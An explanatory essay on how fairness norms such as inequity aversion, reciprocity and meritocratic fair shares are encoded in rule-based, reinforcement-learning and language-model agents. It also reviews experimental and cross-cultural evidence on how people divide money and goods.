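# Moral Values and Fairness Norms in Simulated Agents: Which to Encode, and Whose They Are

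## What does it mean for an AI agent to simulate fairness?

A simulated agent is a program that makes decisions in a modelled society, usually standing in for a person. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists build populations of these agents to study how people share and bargain over money, punish each other and vote on taxes. People's choices in these situations depend partly on what they consider fair, so the agents need a standard of fairness too. An agent simulates fairness when such a standard guides its choices where a person's sense of fairness would, which does not require the program to feel anything. The standard can be a formula the researcher wrote, a pattern the agent learned from rewards, or something a language model learned from text.

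*Social networks affect redistribution decisions and polarization* (Tsvetkova, Olsson and Galesic, 2025) studies support for redistribution by simulating 200 agents of unequal wealth. Each agent sees the wealth of eight others and votes for a flat tax rate between 0 and 100%. The median vote becomes the rate, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. Most agents have less than the average wealth, so if they cared only about their own money and knew the whole distribution, they would vote for a high tax. People in unequal democracies often don't vote that way, so the researchers had to decide what else their agents should care about. They chose inequity aversion, a preference that lowers an agent's utility (the score it tries to maximise) when it has less than others and, more weakly, when it has more.

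The 200-agent model could have used a different fairness norm. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) models a similar vote but gives each voter a "fair tax rate". The rate is 100% for an egalitarian, who wants to equalise all earnings, and zero for a libertarian, who wants to leave earnings as they are. A meritocrat wants to equalise only the differences caused by luck, so their rate depends on how much of the inequality they attribute to luck. Replacing the 200-agent model's egalitarians with libertarians changes the vote without changing anyone's wealth. The choice of norm can even determine which conclusions are possible. *Fairness and Direct Democracy* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2007) shows that poverty can increase redistribution when voters care about fairness, a result that its comparison model of selfish voters does not produce.

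### How agents come to have values

The agents in the tax example are rule-based and belong to an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow individual rules and their interactions produce the social outcome. The designer wrote any values they have into the code, so anyone with the code can read those values, change a number and run the simulation again.

Other agents learn by reinforcement. They act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to collect more of it. The designer writes the reward and leaves the behaviour to training. If the tax voters learned this way and were rewarded for their own after-tax wealth, the poor ones would probably learn to vote for high rates and the rich ones for low rates. If the designer also reduced the reward whenever the group was unequal, some of the rich might learn to vote for higher rates. Both versions contain a value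 judgement, because even rewarding agents only for their own wealth means deciding that they should not care about anyone else's.

In a language-model agent, a program prompts a large language model with a description of the situation, often adding a persona (a description of the person or group whose answer it should give), and turns the reply into an action. Many systems add a memory of earlier events and a planning step. The agent's values come from the text the model was trained on, the later tuning that trained it to follow instructions and suit human raters, and the persona. An agent's assigned values are those the designer gives it through a persona, a reward or a formula. Its default norms are the fairness norms the language model applies when the designer assigns none.

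Separating the two in practice is hard. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of 74 recent studies, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) point out that Western and English-language material dominates the training text, and that models may revert to generic, socially approved answers whatever the persona. Pushing harder on the persona can produce caricature instead. A researcher also cannot open the model and find the fairness rule, as one could in the tax example. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), agents built from survey answers simulate German opinion on phasing out combustion-engine cars, and by the last round they express very strong support for it. The agents take account of each other's views, as people do, so the drift alone does not show whether it came from peer influence or from the model's own leanings.

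### The games behind the data

Much of what researchers know about fairness norms, in people and in agents, comes from three small games with money.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other accepts or rejects the proposal, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected that would offer next to nothing. In practice, proposers typically offer around 40%, and responders often reject offers below 30%. The rejections are better evidence of a concern for fairness than the offers are, because a responder who rejects a low offer gives up money, while a proposer may offer 40% either out of fairness or out of fear of rejection.

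In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so fear of rejection cannot explain any giving. Many dictators still give something, though how much depends on who is watching, how well they know the recipient and whether they earned the money. A small gift may come from someone who thinks an equal split is fair but keeps more out of self-interest.

In a spectator experiment, an uninvolved person decides whether to redistribute earnings between two others, at no cost to themselves. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that later comparisons between countries rely on. After two workers do a job, one has 6 dollars and the other has nothing. The spectator can leave the earnings as they are, or move money so that the workers have 4.50 and 1.50 dollars, or 3 dollars each. One group of spectators learns that luck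 decided who got the 6 dollars, and another learns that the more productive worker got it. A third group is also told that luck decided, but half of any money they move is lost, so an equal split leaves each worker with 2 dollars.

Each spectator in that design sees only one of the three situations, so the results give the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in a population but don't identify each individual's type. Harrs and Sterba had each person decide both a luck case and a merit case, with 4 dollars at stake, which makes it possible to classify individuals. This is useful to anyone building agents, who may want to match a fairness view to a particular income or age. However, about a third of the study's 1,975 American respondents fitted none of the three types.

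### Where the moral choices enter

In the tax model, the agent's fairness rule is inequity aversion. The rule is self-centred rather than a general dislike of inequality, because the agent only compares itself with its neighbours. If money moves from one richer neighbour to another and both stay richer than the agent, the agent's utility does not change, though a spectator who cares about equality would notice the transfer. The rule also ignores where wealth came from, so it cannot represent a meritocrat.

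Modellers make choices when they design the simulated world as well as its agents. In Tsvetkova and colleagues' model, taxation causes no economic loss because no agent works less in response, and the benefits are always shared equally. Agents can vote for more or less redistribution, but not for a scheme that taxes only the very rich or pays only the very poor. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that worries about productivity may limit support for high taxes in real societies. If a modeller who shared those worries built in a loss, like the one in the third spectator group, identical agents could well vote differently.

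Even the layout of the options can affect how much people redistribute. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) had American spectators decide whether to move winnings from the winner of a lottery to the loser. One group typed in an amount, which could be zero. The other group first had to click either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute". The possible divisions were the same, yet 12.3% of the first group moved nothing, compared with 38.0% of the second. Perhaps the extra button made people more comfortable moving nothing, or perhaps they took it as a hint about what the experimenters thought proper; Telle and Tjøtta consider both explanations. With just over 200 spectators, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. A simulated society based on the first group would be noticeably more egalitarian than one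 based on the second.

This is already a matter of calibration, which means setting an agent's numbers from data. The tax model takes its numbers from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who in 1999 estimated how strongly people dislike having less or more than others, largely from ultimatum-game results. They estimated that 30% of people do not mind having less and 10% mind it intensely. Tsvetkova and colleagues call these crude estimates for a generic population. They then ran the vote with 1,440 US residents, in groups of 24. As predicted, taxes were lowest where participants saw only others in the same category, rich or poor. But people voted for much lower taxes than the agents had, and most votes were close to the 20–25% that Americans actually pay. The participants brought a norm about taxation that the calibration did not include. This matters less for the study because the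 researchers used the model only to predict the direction of differences between networks, but a forecast of the tax rate itself would have been badly wrong.

Finally, someone has to choose how to measure the fairness of the outcome. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the experiment, the poor who saw only other poor people ended up poorest and were satisfied with their scores. The poor who saw mostly rich people ended up relatively well off and were among the least satisfied. Which of the two societies ranks higher therefore depends on whether we measure the wealth of the poor or their satisfaction.

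Formal standards of fairness also conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tests language models on equitability (everyone places the same value on their own share), envy-freeness (nobody prefers another person's share) and maximin (the worst-off person is as well off as possible). If three people can receive either 40 each or 50, 50 and 90, the Gini coefficient and envy-freeness favour the first outcome, while maximin favours the second because the worst-off person gets 50 instead of 40.

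The modeller's own outlook can enter the simulation unnoticed at any of these points. Partly for this reason, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, ask modellers to state their assumptions openly. Whether any simulation could be free of such commitments is disputed.

### What the simulation is for

Which values are suitable depends on the simulation's purpose. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. *Different modelling purposes* distinguishes seven purposes and warns that a model built for one needs new justification before it is used for another. For fairness, three purposes cover most cases.

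Researchers who want to predict what people will do need agents with the norms people actually have, attractive or not, and need to check those agents against real behaviour. Language-model agents have a poor record at such prediction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares agents with a real citizens' panel on whether to resume building reactors at Shin-Kori, a South Korean nuclear plant. At the start, 57% of the panel favoured resuming, compared with 29% to 89% of the agents, depending on which of six language models produced the answers. After deliberation, all six agent populations had a majority for halting construction, and none matched the panel's final opinion. Although the subject was energy rather than redistribution, a spread of 60 points from the choice of model alone is a reason for caution about any forecast of this kind. Taillandier and colleagues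 think current methods do not support precise prediction with unconstrained language models, but they accept the same models for serious games and, under some conditions, for exploration.

In exploration, researchers study what would follow if people held a certain norm. The agents' values need not match those of real people, so researchers can legitimately simulate a society of strict egalitarians even if none exists. Their conclusion about what follows from the norm can still be wrong. If the result disappears when they reword the prompt, switch to another language model or change the random seed, it came from the simulation's setup rather than the norm.

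The third purpose is to design an agent or a policy that ought to be fair. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), which has four language models allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany, explicitly examines whether the models' preferences suit European welfare states and whether governments could safely use the models as decision support, not whether those preferences mirror public opinion. Matching public opinion would not be enough for this purpose. If most voters in some country would leave a lottery loser with nothing, an agent that does the same may forecast their votes very well, but someone would still have to argue that it should run the welfare budget.

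Researchers in multi-agent learning faced a similar confusion. Shoham, Powers and Grenager argued in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) that their field was pursuing several distinct agendas and should separate them. One agenda is to describe how people or animals learn, and another is to work out how an artificial agent should learn.

### Describing a norm and endorsing it

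"Most people in this sample accept inequality that comes from work" describes a norm, and an experiment can show it to be false. "Inequality that comes from work is fair" endorses that norm. Counting the spectators who agree can't show that the norm is right without a further premise, such as that the majority's view of fairness ought to prevail.

Melnyk and colleagues note that psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists mostly describe the values people hold, while philosophers also ask which values are right. They give the example of the abolition of slavery, which one can see either as a change in what is morally permissible or as a change in society's values about something that had always been wrong. On either reading, a historian simulating an eighteenth-century port would need agents who accept the slave trade. By coding that acceptance, the historian describes the values of the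 time without taking a position on whether the trade was right.

A "fair" agent can mean one that behaves as people do or one that behaves as it should, and "aligned with human values" has the same two meanings, so the two are easy to confuse. Hosseini and Khanna check language models' answers against formal fairness concepts and, separately, against the choices people make. An answer can pass either check and fail the other. What people accept still matters to a designer because voters can throw out a scheme they find unfair, but their rejection doesn't settle whether the scheme is unfair.

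## How is a conception of fairness turned into a rule an agent can follow?

To give an agent a fairness norm, a designer has to reduce the norm to quantities that a program can compute. The designer must decide whether the agent compares its own payoff with someone else's, the payoffs of two strangers, or what people got with what they wanted, and how much the agent will give up for a fairer result. Economists have worked out several such rules, which give different answers even in very simple cases.

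### Putting a price on inequality

The best-known rule is the formula for inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Suppose an agent ends up with x dollars and the other player with y. The agent's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The agent's utility is the money it gets, minus α for every dollar it is behind the other player or β for every dollar it is ahead. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, an agent that gets 3 dollars while the other gets 7 has a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, so it would rather both got nothing, which has a utility of 0. If it gets the 7 dollars instead, its utility is 7 − 1 = 6.

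Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. At β = 0.5, an agent that is ahead doesn't care whether it keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player, since giving it away closes the gap by two dollars. At β = 1, it would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They put no upper limit on α. An agent with α = 4 that is behind will pay up to a dollar to make the other player lose 1.25 dollars.

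In the ultimatum game, the formula yields an exact rule for the responder. Call the whole sum 1 and the responder's share s. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which has a utility of 0. Accepting an offer below half gives the responder s and the proposer 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. The responder therefore accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so the smallest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α).

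| α | Smallest share the responder accepts | Fraction of people with this α, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

The threshold stays below half however large α becomes. Fehr and Schmidt chose the fractions to fit the results of ultimatum experiments, and they called their check of the numbers against other games crude. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) later pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average β of 0.331. The α values in the table average 0.85, nearly twice as much, while Fehr and Schmidt's β values average 0.315.

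Giving every agent the average α would be a mistake, though. If all responders had α = 0.467, each would accept any offer above about 24%, every proposer who knew this would offer at least that much, and nobody would reject an offer. The model can produce the rejections that experimenters see only if people differ, or at least if proposers don't know whom they are facing.

Those differences also affect how selfish agents behave. If a proposer with β = 0 faces a random responder from the table, an offer of a third is accepted nine times in ten and leaves the proposer with two thirds, for an average of 60% of the sum. An offer of a quarter leaves the proposer more, but four responders in ten reject it, so the average falls to 45%. The proposer therefore offers a third even though it doesn't care about fairness.

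This makes it harder to infer values from behaviour. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α and β for language models by having them play ultimatum games over sums of 2 to 10, with 100 repetitions of each configuration. The responder's threshold, s, gives α directly, as α = s/(1 − 2s). But the offers are whole numbers, so a model that accepts 3 out of 10 and rejects 2 could have any α between 0.33 and 0.75. The study estimates β from the average offer, which is riskier because a proposer may also offer more to avoid rejection.

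The dictator game removes that fear, and the formula predicts behaviour badly there. A dictator with β below 0.5 should keep everything, and one with β above 0.5 should give exactly half. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing and 20% gave half, but the other 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the failure and suggest replacing the straight line with a curve, so that each extra dollar of a lead bothers the agent more than the one before. Such a dictator gives until the remaining lead no longer bothers it enough to give more. A modeller whose agents make donations or vote on intermediate tax rates should probably use the curve.

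In other settings, an agent's fairness rule may have no visible effect. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who takes the best one. They prove that the responder ends up with the whole sum whatever the proposers' α and β. A proposer who holds back can't prevent an unequal outcome, because someone else will win instead, so even a very inequity-averse proposer does better by outbidding the rest. Human proposers in four countries reached this outcome within about six rounds. A modeller who saw only the market could easily mistake inequity-averse agents for selfish ones.

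### Why the formula never refuses a generous offer

When the responder's share is above half, the responder is ahead by 2s − 1, and accepting has a utility of s − β(2s − 1). Since β is less than 1, this is always more than s − (2s − 1) = 1 − s, which is never negative, so the agent accepts every offer above half. People in a few societies sometimes reject such offers, and no permitted values of α and β can reproduce that behaviour.

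A designer could lift the restriction. With α and β both at 1.5, the agent accepts offers between 37.5% and 75% and rejects the rest. But it would also destroy its own money in any other situation where it was ahead and had no cheaper way to close the gap. Someone who refuses a large gift because accepting would create a debt has no reason to destroy their own money, so the altered formula would match the refusals in the ultimatum game but go wrong outside it.

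Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but they leave them out because such people hardly affect the outcomes of the games in their paper. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this preference in language-model agents. Its utility function puts a weight on the gap between the two players' earnings, and a negative weight means that the agent seeks inequality. The study estimates the weights separately for each game, whereas Fehr and Schmidt proposed estimating a person's α and β in one game and testing whether the same values predicted that person's choices in another.

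### Judging intentions as well as payoffs

Inequity aversion depends only on who ends up with what. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) starts from the observation that people help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind, even when doing so leaves them worse off. An agent that follows this rule has to judge the other player's intentions, which it does by comparing what that player chose with what they could have chosen.

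Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate the calculation. Player 1 chooses among four pairs of payoffs, with player 1's payoff listed first: (3, 9), (4, 5), (7, 1) and (−1, −1). The most player 1 can give player 2 is 9, and the least is 1, leaving aside the last option because it is worse for both. Rabin takes the midpoint, 5, as the equitable payoff. Kindness is player 2's payoff minus this midpoint, divided by the full range of player 2's possible payoffs, which is 10 here (from −1 to 9). Giving 9 therefore has a kindness of (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, giving 5 has 0, giving 1 has −0.4, and the mutually harmful option has −0.6.

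The agent then maximises

U = own payoff + (the other's kindness to me) × (1 + my kindness to the other)

The agent gains by being kind to a player who has been kind. If the other player has been unkind, the product changes sign and the agent gains by hurting them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a version with low stakes, both get 0.8 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.2 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose each expects the other to cooperate. Each then gives the other's choice a kindness value of 0.5, because the other could have taken more. Cooperating yields 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.55, and defecting yields 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.45, so both cooperate. If the payoffs are five times as large, cooperating yields 4.75 and defecting yields 6.25, so both defect. Rabin intended this, because he thought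 people would be less willing to act fairly when it meant giving up more. Mutual defection is also stable at any stakes, since a player who expects the other to defect sees no kindness to repay.

Now suppose that player 2 has no choice and must cooperate. Player 1's payoffs are unchanged, but player 2's cooperation has a kindness of zero because there was no alternative. Rabin's agent defects, however low the stakes. An inequity-averse agent with β above one third would cooperate in both versions, because its rule penalises being 1.2 ahead regardless of why the other player cooperated. If a simulation includes conscripts, compulsory insurance or taxpayers who can't evade, the choice between the two rules may determine whether any agents cooperate in return.

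The psychological evidence supports neither rule completely. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 experiment by Blount in which responders received ultimatum offers from either a proposer or a random device. Some rejected unequal offers even from the device, which a pure theory of intentions cannot explain. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had made the offer, so α differed between the two conditions. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α can represent resentment of bad intentions as well as dislike of inequality, provided the model only covers games where people choose their offers. The α values for Tsvetkova and colleagues' tax voters come largely from ultimatum games, so they may well be too high if nobody in the simulated society chose the inequality.

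Rabin's model is also much harder to program. It covers only two players, and each agent needs beliefs about what the other will do and about what the other expects it to do. The model doesn't explain refused gifts either, because a generous offer counts as kind and the agent responds to kindness by accepting.

### Luck, performance and the fair share

Neither rule suits a spectator who divides other people's money. Inequity aversion is self-centred, so a spectator with 10 dollars has no reason to redistribute between two poorer workers. Its average lead over them is 7 dollars whether they have 6 and 0 dollars or 3 each.

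A spectator needs a target instead. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, write the rule as a penalty for missing it. Let f be the share that the spectator thinks the high earner should have, and s the share the high earner actually gets. The spectator chooses s to minimise

|s − f|^k

where k determines how much worse a large miss is than a small one. The egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian views are three ways to set f. For an egalitarian, f is always one half. For a libertarian, it is whatever share the high earner already had. For a meritocrat, it depends on what caused the difference in earnings.

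Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, ran the 6-dollar spectator experiment with Americans and Norwegians. If redistribution costs nothing, the three views lead to these divisions:

| View | Luck decided who got the 6 dollars | The better performer got the 6 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Meritocrat | 3 and 3 | More for the better performer, possibly 6 and 0 |
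| Libertarian | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |

The meritocrat's entry for performance is vague because the view itself leaves the size of the better performer's share open. If one worker finished 60 tasks and the other 40, a meritocrat might want to pay them in proportion, 3.60 and 2.40 dollars, or might accept a contest in which the winner takes everything. Cappelen and colleagues require only that the better performer get more than half. The designer also has to decide what counts as merit. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden define it as productivity, so their meritocrat pays a naturally quick worker more than a slower one who tried just as hard. Someone who regards talent as another kind of luck would define merit differently. The definition matters in an agent-based model of a labour market because the programmer has to tie merit to a particular variable.

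Meritocrats also need a rule for cases in which they don't know why one worker earned more. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the worker with 6 dollars performed better, and a meritocrat thinks the better performer should have it all. With k = 1, the spectator minimises the expected size of the error by letting the high earner keep all 6 dollars. With k = 2, the spectator gives the high earner 75%, or 4.50 dollars. As k grows very large, the spectator splits the money equally unless the cause is certain, to avoid the worst outcome, which is leaving the deserving worker with nothing.

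Cappelen and colleagues tested this with 222 students, who divided 20 dollars between pairs of workers under seven levels of uncertainty. Most of the meritocrats moved towards an equal split as uncertainty rose, though some moved much further than others. Surveys of the general population in the United States and Norway found the same tendency. An agent that splits money equally may therefore be an egalitarian or a cautious meritocrat, and the two would respond differently to better information about who did the work.

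The share of people who hold each view varies by country. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås and colleagues found the meritocratic view most prevalent in the West.

### Criteria for dividing goods

These experiments divide money, which is easy to split and worth the same to everyone in them, but an agent that allocates houses, shifts or hospital equipment must handle goods that can't be split and that people value differently. Equitability (everyone values their own share equally, or as nearly so as possible), envy-freeness (no one prefers another's share) and maximin (the worst-off person does as well as possible) all apply to such goods. Two other common criteria are proportionality, under which each of n people gets a share they value at no less than 1/n of all the goods together, and total welfare, under which the best allocation is the one with the largest sum of the values people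 place on their own shares.

Hosseini and Khanna illustrate most of these with three goods and two people. Person 1 values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The agent may leave goods unallocated.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values | Total | Criterion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 and 40 | 85 | Envy-freeness |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 | 70 | Equitability |
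| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | 110 | Maximin |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 | 120 | Total welfare |

In the envy-free allocation, person 1 values their own good at 45 and person 2's at 20, while person 2 values their own good at 40 and person 1's at 35. Nobody receives good 3. Giving it to person 2 would take nothing from person 1 and would produce the maximin allocation, but person 1 would then envy person 2's two goods, which are worth 55 to person 1. Giving it to person 1 would make person 2 envious instead. An agent that insists on envy-freeness therefore has to discard good 3.

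The equitable allocation leaves both people worse off than the envy-free one, with 35 each instead of 45 and 40. Giving nobody anything would be just as equal, so a designer who wants equitability will usually add a condition to rule out waste, such as Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. If the agent must hand out all three goods, the smallest possible gap between the two people is 20, and two allocations achieve it.

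Each person's values add up to 100, so a proportional division would have to give each person at least 50, and no division here does. Maximin and total welfare rank all the possible allocations, so an agent can always pick the best one. Envy-freeness and proportionality are tests that an allocation passes or fails, so an agent that uses one of them also needs instructions for when several allocations pass and for when none does.

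The conflict would disappear if person 1 could compensate person 2 in money. In the allocation with the highest total, person 1 gets 80 and person 2 gets 40, so a payment of 20 leaves both with 60. Neither then envies the other, both have more than half of what they think everything is worth, and no other arrangement gives the worst-off person more. Hosseini and Khanna's model allows for money and adds it directly to the value of the goods. In a simulated divorce or inheritance, whether the modeller includes money may matter more than which criterion the agents follow.

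The criteria also differ in whether they compare values between people. Suppose person 2 doubles all their stated values, to 70, 80 and 50. Person 2 now states a higher value than person 1 for every good, so an agent that maximises total welfare gives person 2 everything. The original envy-free allocation is still envy-free, because that test only compares values stated by the same person. Equitability, maximin and total welfare all require the designer to assume that 45 means the same thing for both people. Most simulations stipulate this, which is harmless when the values are invented but much less so when they come from surveys or from prompting a language model.

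### Need, status and procedure

Person 2's value of 40 for good 2 might reflect a need for a wheelchair or a liking for a certain wine. Hosseini and Khanna's criteria use only the valuations, though they point to earlier experiments in which recipients' needs and merit affected how people allocated goods. A designer could give needs a larger weight, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a need and how large the weight should be.

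The criteria also treat people as interchangeable, so exchanging the names of two agents with the same values changes nothing. Many customs do distinguish between people. An eldest son may inherit the land, for example, or an elder may receive the first portion of a meal. The spectator's formula can accommodate such a custom if the designer sets the fair share f to what the custom prescribes. It is less clear how to do this with inequity aversion, whose natural target is an equal payoff.

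Fehr and Schmidt justify the equal target by pointing out that strangers enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, they expect people to choose whom they compare themselves with. They cite evidence that workers in non-union firms compare themselves only with their colleagues, while teachers' unions compare their wages with those in other school districts. They also think people's aversion to inequality probably depends on whether they are dealing with a friend or doing business with a stranger. A modeller could give every agent a separate α and β for each of the others, but a society of 200 agents would need 39,800 pairs of numbers, far more than any experiment has measured.

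Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, particularly whether they apply the same rules to everyone and remain neutral. Suppose two equally qualified people want one job, and the manager can either toss a coin or choose the candidate who is a friend. Either way, one person gets the job and the other gets nothing, so any rule that takes only the final payoffs as input must rate the two decisions equally. To distinguish them, the modeller has to record the procedure as part of the outcome, for example by noting whether both candidates had the same chance.

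### Making respectful treatment measurable

Rule-based agents usually exchange numbers, so manners aren't an issue. Language-model agents exchange sentences, and two messages can propose the same split in very different ways. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) adapts the concept of interactional fairness from organisational psychology to these agents. Its two parts are interpersonal fairness, which means respectful treatment, and informational fairness, which means giving a clear, honest and adequate explanation. Binkyte treats both as properties of what the agents write, without assuming that the agents feel anything.

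After an exchange, the receiving agent fills in an evaluation card, on which it rates the other agent from 1 to 5 on respect and from 1 to 5 on explanation, gives a reason for each rating, quotes a notable phrase and suggests a better explanation. The questions behind the ratings come from a scale that psychologists use with employees, and include whether the other agent was polite, avoided dismissive remarks and provided relevant context. To score a whole system, Binkyte gives the two ratings equal weight by default, adds them up over all of an agent's interactions and averages the sums across agents. An agent that has more exchanges therefore gets a higher score even if it is no more polite, so scores are comparable only between agents with the same number of exchanges.

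Binkyte tried the card on a negotiation over ten tokens. One agent, running on GPT-4, proposed a split of 5–5, or of 6–4 or 7–3 in its own favour. The prompt told it to be respectful or dismissive, and to give a clear reason or a vague one. The prompt also described the setting as collaborative or competitive. The second agent rated the message and accepted or rejected the split. Binkyte ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for a total of 120 negotiations.

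The split mattered most. In the collaborative setting, agents mostly accepted 5–5 whatever the wording, accepted 6–4 only when the message was both respectful and well explained, and almost always rejected 7–3. But they also rejected some equal splits. In one case, the proposer offered half but said it would handle the most complex and critical work itself. The second agent rated the explanation 4 out of 5 but rejected the offer because of its demeaning tone. An inequity-averse responder would have accepted, since an equal split involves no inequity. Rabin's kindness measure wouldn't capture the insult either, because it depends only on payoffs.

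The experiment shows that the ratings change with wording, as a useful measure should. It is weaker evidence that language-model agents care about respect without being told to. The prompt told the second agent to assess tone and justification and to decide based on perceived fairness, so when it rejected an offer for rudeness, it may simply have been following instructions. A better test would give the responder only the rules of the game. Binkyte also used statistical models to compare the influences on acceptance, and found that respect mattered more in the collaborative setting and explanation more in the competitive one. Each setting had only 60 negotiations, so that difference is a hypothesis to test on a larger sample.

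The card also leaves the standard of politeness to the language model that fills it in. People in one workplace may find "I'm taking five, you take five" insulting, while people in another may find it efficient. A modeller who wants to simulate either workplace would have to compare the language model's ratings with those of people who work there.

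## How far do people's fairness norms differ between and within societies?

A fairness formula needs data from real people, and for decades most of those people were university students. Students play the ultimatum game in much the same way everywhere, offering 40–45% of the money on average and rejecting offers of 20% about half the time. This could mean that all humans share a norm, or only that students resemble one another.

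### Bargaining in fifteen small societies

To find out, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), took the game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Their longer account, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), counts three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn farmers, four of nomadic herders and two of settled farmers. The sum at stake was worth a day or two's wages. Most players did not know whom they were playing with, and the researchers left out anyone who didn't seem to understand the rules. These are some of the results:

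| Group | Country | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camp | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, big camp | Tanzania | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Lamelara, whale hunters in Indonesia, made the highest offers, at 58% on average.

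The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, even though more than three quarters of the offers, about 16, were below 30%. If their dislike of being behind followed the fractions that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, at least four in ten responders would have rejected an offer that low. That would have produced six or more rejections, but there was only one. A modeller who used those fractions for a Machiguenga village would therefore predict far too much conflict.

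The Au and the Gnau rejected offers above half nearly as often as low ones. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion model can't reproduce this pattern with any parameter values they allow. Henrich and colleagues attribute the refusals to responders treating a generous offer from a stranger as a debt, in line with local gift-giving customs. Under these customs, someone who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, must repay it when the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the recipient in a subordinate position.

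Offers varied for reasons other than fear of rejection. Tsimané responders rejected no offers, yet the most common offer among the Tsimané was half. In every society where the researchers could estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most, the average offer was higher, except among the Hadza, whose proposers came close to that amount.

Two features of economic life predicted a group's average offer: market integration, meaning how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life, and how much the group gains from working together. A Lamelara canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more, who then need a way to share the whale, while Machiguenga families produce nearly everything on their own. Together, the two features accounted for 68% of the variation in average offers between groups. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers. The 68% is suggestive, but it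 comes from fewer than twenty groups, which the researchers themselves ranked on both features. It also does not show that markets make people generous, since generous people may find it easier to trade.

Henrich and colleagues think players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled, and then did what was proper in it. The clearest example came from another game, in which players contributed to a common pot that the experimenter enlarged and shared out equally. The Orma quickly named it after *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their money. The Machiguenga, who have no such institution, contributed 22%. The Hadza share meat widely, but many hunters do so reluctantly, because they fear gossip and ostracism. In the ultimatum game, the Hadza made low offers and often rejected them. If this explanation is right, people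 have norms for particular situations, and a single fairness parameter for each agent will not transfer well from one game to another.

Offers also varied within one people. Among the Hadza, the average offer was 13 points higher in the big camp than in the small one. With a few dozen players in each camp, some of that gap may be chance.

### Luck, merit and cost in sixty countries

In 2010, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticised behavioural scientists for making claims about all of humanity from samples that were entirely WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Almås, Cappelen and colleagues apply this criticism to research on redistribution in *Attitudes to inequality* (2022). They knew of no large comparison that included poorer, non-Western countries. Studies of small-scale societies could not fill this gap because very few people live in such societies.

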